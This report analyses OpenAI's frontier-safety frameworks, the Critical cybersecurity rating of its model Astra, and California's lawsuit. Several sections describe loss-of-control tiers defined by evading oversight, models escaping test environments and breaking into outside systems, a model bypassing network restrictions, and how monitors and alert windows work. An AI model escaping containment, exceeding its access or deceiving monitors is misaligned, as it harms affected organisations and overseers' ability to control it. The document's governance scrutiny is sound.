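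Tier 1 roughly combines the Low and Medium levels that OpenAI dropped in 2025. In cybersecurity, it ranges from help no better than public resources to "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" that use known methods. In biology, it includes models that give experts minor help.

Because OpenAI lowered the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic but not the thresholds, a model in the lowest tier could contribute to an incident that meets the same document's definition of catastrophic. For example, a model that gives a trained chemist a little help with a known nerve agent belongs in Tier 1, but the chemist might use the agent to kill 100 people in a railway station.

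OpenAI could answer that the chemist might have managed without the model, in which case the model didn't contribute materially to the deaths. It could also point out that it bases its release decision on the risk remaining after safeguards, not on the tier alone, so it could hold back a Tier 1 model that it considered too dangerous. But OpenAI doesn't say how much remaining risk is acceptable, so the lower definition of harm makes the document stricter only if the people who judge the risk take that definition into account.

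Similarly, OpenAI names nuclear and radiological weapons in one of its four risk categories, but it mentions only biological and chemical threats in Tier 2 of that category, and its examples of dangerous capabilities in Tier 3 are biological. The company repeats much of its 2025 explanation for not setting nuclear thresholds.

### Three tiers for loss of control

The Frontier Governance Framework goes further than the Preparedness Framework on loss of control, which OpenAI defines as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition includes cases where a model, acting on its own, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Each tier combines how well a model performs with how well it evades oversight.

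| Tier | Ability to do complex work | Ability to evade oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but doesn't approach an expert's level | Deceives only in narrow tests that strongly prompt it to |
| 2 | Has about the same impact as an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably avoids detection in several kinds of test, including monitoring of its chain of thought |
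| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitors can't reliably detect or rule out evasion |

Most of these abilities fall under the Research Categories of 2025, which have no thresholds. The new tiers at least describe what a more dangerous model could do. One Tier 2 example is a model that plants software vulnerabilities that expert reviewers miss. A Tier 3 model can acquire resources and expand its capacity while people try to stop it.

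OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory "outside of risks related to AI self-improvement". This exception is hard to apply because none of the three tiers mentions AI research. OpenAI may mean that the Preparedness Framework's self-improvement thresholds are already established, but it didn't copy them into the legal document.

Combining the two abilities also leaves some models without a tier. Under the 2025 version, a superhuman AI researcher whose monitors catch every attempt at deception would be Critical in self-improvement. In the legal document, it would be too capable for Tier 1 but not evasive enough for Tier 2 or 3, unless OpenAI treats either ability as sufficient. Such a model might still improve AI systems faster than people could check them.

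Another reason Tier 3 is difficult to test is that it depends on the monitors as well as the model. A company with weak monitors should place a model in Tier 3 sooner, which is cautious, but the weak monitors may also keep it from noticing that the model belongs there.

### What OpenAI must do at each tier

The Preparedness Framework links specific requirements to each threshold, up to a halt in development at Critical, but OpenAI attached no specific safeguards to the tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework. Its general rule is that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". When the risk is acceptable, the company may also approve continued development and internal use. This suggests that it could withhold approval when the risk is too high, but OpenAI doesn't promise in the document to stop development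 at Tier 3.

The legal document does add some procedures. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. For its most capable models in the EU, it will decide every six months whether to update the model's safety report. OpenAI also describes how it detects and investigates safety incidents, and promises to report them to the authorities when the law requires it. The 2025 Preparedness Framework has no section on such incidents.

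### How OpenAI records changes

In section 7 of the document, OpenAI promises to record every material update in a changelog, with a justification, and to publish this within 30 days. The legal department oversees updates and decides which are necessary. OpenAI presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. The company will also assess the whole document at least once a year. If it finds that it hasn't followed the EU code, it will write a plan to correct this.

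This is a firmer commitment than anything in the Preparedness Framework, where OpenAI published an incomplete changelog in 2025 and didn't promise one for later versions. But OpenAI decides which updates are material, so an edit it considers minor needs no entry. The changelog also covers only the legal document, so a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, such as the one OpenAI announced in August 2026, would need an entry only if it led to a material change in that document. The public may therefore learn less about that rewrite from the legal duty to justify changes than it would if the Preparedness Framework were still OpenAI's framework under California law.

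### Which document California law applied to

OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly named a framework for the California law before 28 May 2026, although the law took effect in January. The Preparedness Framework is the most likely candidate. Nolan reported that OpenAI replied to the Midas Project in February, and that reply didn't deny that the law applied to the Preparedness Framework. The new document also refers to the "existing Preparedness Framework" and doesn't mention any earlier legal framework.

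If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under California's law, it was probably incomplete. The law requires a framework to explain how the company responds to critical safety incidents, and OpenAI had written the Preparedness Framework five months before the governor signed the law. That gap is a good reason to write a new document, but OpenAI could also have added a section to the old one.

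The Frontier Governance Framework probably reduced the commitments California can enforce against OpenAI. Before May, the state could argue that the company had a legal duty to halt development at Critical and to apply misalignment safeguards at High. That argument is much harder to make now that OpenAI has named a legal framework that contains neither promise. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as "now legally binding under California law". In July, after the Hugging Face breach, Nolan called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment and not a legal requirement.

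Someone could still argue that parts of the Preparedness Framework are binding. OpenAI wrote that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the Frontier Governance Framework cites an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of who makes decisions. That might bring the appendix under the law, but it is a weak basis for enforcing the rest. The new document also doesn't excuse anything OpenAI did before publishing it, so the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex still depends on the earlier text.

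OpenAI may have needed to justify the switch publicly. If it replaced its legal framework with one that omits some of the original's firmest promises, that looks like a material modification under California law. OpenAI's announcement explained the new document's purpose but didn't list the promises it left out. The company could answer that it added a document and left the old one unchanged.

### Anthropic's earlier split and outside assessments

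Anthropic had already divided its policies in the same way. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major AI company to detail its plans for the California law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It said a new Frontier Compliance Framework would meet its legal duties, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Anthropic announced this before the law took effect, so it was clear from the first day which document applied.

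Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, criticised this arrangement, apparently before OpenAI adopted it. She found Anthropic's legal document much thinner than its voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations, and predicted that other companies would follow. She thought an audit of such a document would achieve little because Anthropic had designed it to be easy to pass. Her description fits OpenAI's document well, though OpenAI did add the rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk.

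One argument for the split is that a company can experiment with more ambitious commitments, and publish them, without legal risk if it keeps them in a voluntary policy. Gallagher also cites Dean Ball, who considers the law's flexibility a strength because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. That is a good argument against writing technical thresholds into law, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI should leave its promise to halt at Critical out of the document the state can enforce.

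Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 that the California law should go further, a year after lobbying against it. One expert told Fortune that additional rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI could have made its own obligations stricter without new legislation by moving more of the Preparedness Framework into its legal document.

The closest thing to an independent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June, six days after OpenAI published the new document. They gave OpenAI a C+ for its safety frameworks, behind only Anthropic's B-, but that grade covers all of OpenAI's frameworks, not just the new one. The institute included OpenAI among five companies that had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached,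 but concluded that these frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

That criticism applies to the new document. OpenAI writes that its cybersecurity tiers "seek to quantify" what models can do, but none of the tiers contains a number. OpenAI also says that it "may" consult outside experts. The institute wants OpenAI to end leadership's power to overrule SAG, but the new document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the rules on using that power. The institute also wants OpenAI to notify the authorities whenever a model crosses a risk threshold. In the new document, OpenAI promises to report externally only those incidents that the law requires it to report, and a model can reach Tier 3 without causing such an incident.

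## The Critical cybersecurity level in 2026 and the promised rewrite

Until August 2026, OpenAI had never said that one of its models might be Critical, so nobody had seen its rules for that level in use. Three commitments in the 2025 version matter here:

1. **Halt:** If a model is Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard.
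2. **Update:** OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical.
3. **Yearly review:** OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year.

OpenAI worded the halt more firmly than the update or the review, but put it only in a table, in the column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". The main text requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk while a Critical model is in development, which would let development continue with those safeguards in place. OpenAI only expects to make the update. It promises to carry out the review, but it can do so without changing or announcing anything.

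### From suspicion to release in 27 days

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of some of its models, with reduced safeguards, when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

Astra was a different model, still unreleased, and OpenAI says it had no part in the incident. Its path to release was short:

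- **7 August:** In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announces that it "cannot rule out" Critical for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It pauses internal work on Astra that doesn't yet meet stricter security controls.
- **18 August:** OpenAI reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause covered its latest models intended for release. The largest planned RL run is still on hold, and OpenAI says it will "evolve" the framework.
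- **28 August:** OpenAI restarts the large run.
- **1 September:** In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI names Astra its first Critical model and judges its safeguards good enough for release.
- **3 September:** The rollout begins. OpenAI keeps the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. In Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, Fortune had reported the restriction two days earlier.

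It is unclear how much of the two-week pause was a response to Astra's hacking ability. In September, OpenAI said it had paused "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its training systems. It had disclosed that incident on 21 July, so if the pause began soon afterwards, it ended before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Only the restrictions of 7 August clearly followed from the Astra finding.

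### The evidence for the rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra took control of the program far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and needed far less text. During the test it also found two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) and used them in an attack.

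OpenAI's experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a single file. For the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

The threshold requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, but the examples OpenAI published cover very few. OpenAI also didn't specify which of the two criteria for Critical that Astra had met, though its description fits the one about exploits. It may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have reasoned that a model able to break a leading browser and operating system could break much else. OpenAI could have used the word "many" to justify a lower rating and avoid extra work and delay, but it resolved the doubt in favour of the higher one.

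### What served as the Critical standard

The halt ends once OpenAI has specified what would meet a Critical standard. In the 2025 version, OpenAI refers readers to appendices for the High standard but not for the Critical standard.

The closest thing to one in OpenAI's August and September posts is a passage in *Path to Astra*. It says OpenAI's safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to carry out attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. OpenAI must also be able to detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own, as a second layer behind "a very high standard for alignment". This requirement applies during development as well as after release.

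Neither requirement has a pass mark. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, for example, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. OpenAI's other safeguards, including classifiers and account monitoring, might catch those requests. A stated standard would let readers judge whether these safeguards together are enough for a Critical model. OpenAI concluded that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the same phrase it uses for High.

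The requirement about the model's own actions partly restores the 2023 rule on dependable evidence, and OpenAI collected such evidence for Astra. It took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face incident and set up decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The result is encouraging, but it is somewhat weaker evidence than the same result from a less capable model, because Astra had also shown that it could sometimes deceive its monitors when testers pushed it to.

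OpenAI's most exact requirements are in its post of 18 August. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A model could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detected a problem. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers. Someone inside the company could check these figures, but they aren't a standard for Critical, because they describe OpenAI's "current implementation" and also apply to training and testing Sol-level models.

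Astra's system card includes further test results and describes more of the security measures. But a system card records what OpenAI did for one model and doesn't commit the company to doing the same for the next.

### Whether a partial pause was a halt

The answer depends on when the duty to halt begins and when it ends, and the 2025 version is unclear about both.

| The duty begins when OpenAI ... | It ends when OpenAI ... | Period | Result |
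|---|---|---|---|
| designates the model Critical | has specified safeguards | None, since the safeguards came first | Kept |
| cannot rule out Critical | lists stricter controls | Hours, on 6–7 August | Kept |
| cannot rule out Critical | sets requirements for its large training runs | 7 to 28 August | Not kept, because some Astra training continued |
| cannot rule out Critical | writes a Critical standard into the framework | From 7 August, with no clear end | Not kept |

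The argument that OpenAI complied depends on the word "specified", which allows OpenAI to resume work once it has set out the safeguards, even if it hasn't finished building them everywhere. On 7 August it listed isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, encryption of the model's weights and more monitoring, and it paused any work that didn't meet these requirements. On this view, work that already met them could continue.

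OpenAI could add that Astra wasn't officially Critical until 1 September, so it acted more than three weeks before a strict reader could have demanded action. A complete stop would also have delayed the research on making Astra safer, which OpenAI moved to the secured systems first. The 2023 version of the framework had explicitly allowed such work to continue during a halt.

According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously publicly slowed a model because of its hacking ability.

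The case against is that OpenAI kept training Astra. OpenAI said on 18 August that some Astra training and tests already met the new requirements, while "a significant number" of jobs were still paused. The computing power used for RL on Astra-class models fell sharply that month, but not to zero.

OpenAI's later account also suggests that its standard was incomplete in August. OpenAI continued smaller runs but held back the larger ones "while we established higher bars" for their training environment, so the 7 August list can't have covered everything the larger runs needed.

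The argument from the official rating is also weak. OpenAI applied its usual "cannot rule out" caution to Astra's security controls, and it is hard to see why the halt should have required firmer evidence.

Press accounts described the rule in weaker terms than the framework does. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, although the framework's word is "halt". Twelve days later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures and observed that "neither is stopping".

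OpenAI probably served the rule's purpose without following its wording. Someone who read "halt further development" in 2025 would have expected work on the model to stop. OpenAI instead reviewed the work job by job and stopped the parts it considered unsafe. This may well be the better approach, since a training run in a sealed environment with a working monitor is much less dangerous than one that can reach the internet. But OpenAI hadn't written the rule that way beforehand, so it decided what the standard was, which jobs met it and when the halt was over while it had a nearly finished model to release.

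### The missing update and the yearly review

OpenAI reached Critical before updating the framework. When it rated Astra on 1 September, it restated the April 2025 threshold almost word for word and had not yet made the changes it had announced two weeks earlier. This isn't a breach, because OpenAI had written "expect" and not "promise". The delay still mattered, because an update was the obvious place to write down a Critical standard before a particular model's release depended on it.

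OpenAI has a partial excuse, since only six months passed between its first High rating in cybersecurity and the warning about Astra, and a standard written in spring 2026 would have missed what the company learned from the Hugging Face incident. But sixteen months had passed since the 2025 version, and by the end of 2025 OpenAI knew its models were getting better at hacking very quickly. Even a poor standard would have given outsiders something to compare the safeguards with, and OpenAI could have revised it after July.

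The yearly review was due by 15 April 2026, but OpenAI doesn't mention one in its August posts on the framework. If OpenAI did hold a review, it left the cybersecurity thresholds unchanged four months before its models reached the highest one, Critical.

### What OpenAI published after announcing the rewrite

OpenAI said it would change the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together "across training and deployment". The July incident, in which a test for dangerous capabilities was itself dangerous, makes the reason fairly clear. The main text of the 2025 version sets no conditions for where OpenAI may test a model with its refusals removed.

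The announcement gave no date or draft thresholds for the rewrite, though OpenAI intended to involve outside organisations. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing another version. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one by early December 2026, although an update that attracted no news coverage would be easy to miss, so this report has no new definitions to compare with those of 2025. Other documents from OpenAI indicate what the rewrite may change.

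OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous as those industries do.

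The work of Apollo Research at OpenAI gives an idea of what such an argument might contain. As Mowshowitz reports, the team is to assess four claims:

- Training did not reward the model for working against its developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not tried it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

If any one of these fails, the argument depends more on the others. For example, if the tests turn out to be weak, OpenAI would depend more on being able to read the model's reasoning.

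The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the September guidelines, such as storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and stopping work if a model recognises that it is being tested more often than a set limit allows. OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to disguise its reasoning. The guidelines cover RL training but not internal or external deployment.

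This documentation is so far only a recommendation. Making it compulsory would tighten the framework. Apart from security controls at High, the 2025 version requires safeguards during development only for models at or near Critical. The new requirement would apply to every frontier RL run, whatever the model's level. OpenAI wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", which could mean the next Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

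Eight days earlier, on 20 September, a model in training had used a misconfigured internet service to get around its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for eleven days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. The framework's thresholds did not require this stop, which was much broader than the selective one in August that followed the finding that Astra might be Critical.

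ITHome was describing *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November. The post divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with safeguards suited to each. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and no longer connects training environments to the live internet. Once employees can use a model with the company's code and messages, OpenAI relies more on alignment and monitoring. It can also now stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, but a person must still decide to give that order.

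In the post, OpenAI describes safety cases as part of its process. The safety cases and the reviews between stages fill a gap in the 2025 version, where the main checks come before release. The post doesn't appear to introduce any new capability thresholds.

OpenAI has since proposed thresholds for the whole industry. The Greek technology magazine InfoCom reported on 1 December that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Each time a model was about to pass a limit, the company would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards. For the first limit, it would have to prove that people could still monitor the model. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

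This resembles the order of events OpenAI expected in 2025, with the standard in place before the model arrives. The main difficulty is measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has released, because they come from its internal code.

### Who maintains the thresholds

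OpenAI's Preparedness team changed shortly before the company first had to apply the Critical level. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. But OpenAI told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

The two accounts partly agree. The Financial Times wrote that OpenAI had given responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI confirmed that it has research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement, who all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. In the original article, published before OpenAI responded, Constantin argued that no single team now has the whole picture.

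Before that, one person had held the job. SiliconANGLE (2025) described a December 2025 listing for a head of preparedness, who would develop threat models, run tests and set risk thresholds. After the reorganisation, the three leaders and Jain presumably draft any changes to the thresholds. Under the 2025 version, SAG still has to approve the threat models behind them, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

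The reorganisation didn't break any rule, because OpenAI had stopped naming the team in the framework in 2025. It could even help, if the people who set a threshold work closely with those who build the safeguards. But the three leaders OpenAI named match the three Tracked Categories. Its statement didn't say who was responsible for long-range autonomy, sandbagging or the other Research Categories, or for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Someone at OpenAI may well be, but these are the subjects that separate teams are most likely to miss. The July and September incidents had more to do with autonomy and evading controls than with hacking ability alone.

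### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. He alleges that the company knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and that its safety promises are deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models in a flawed environment despite knowing they were dangerous.

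OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company faces. It cited its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published since July.

The news reports describe claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. These claims don't depend on which document OpenAI has named as its framework under the state's AI safety law. If a court accepts that a company can deceive the public through its safety promises, the wording of the voluntary Preparedness Framework could become evidence. OpenAI would then have a reason to word the next version more carefully, and perhaps to promise less.
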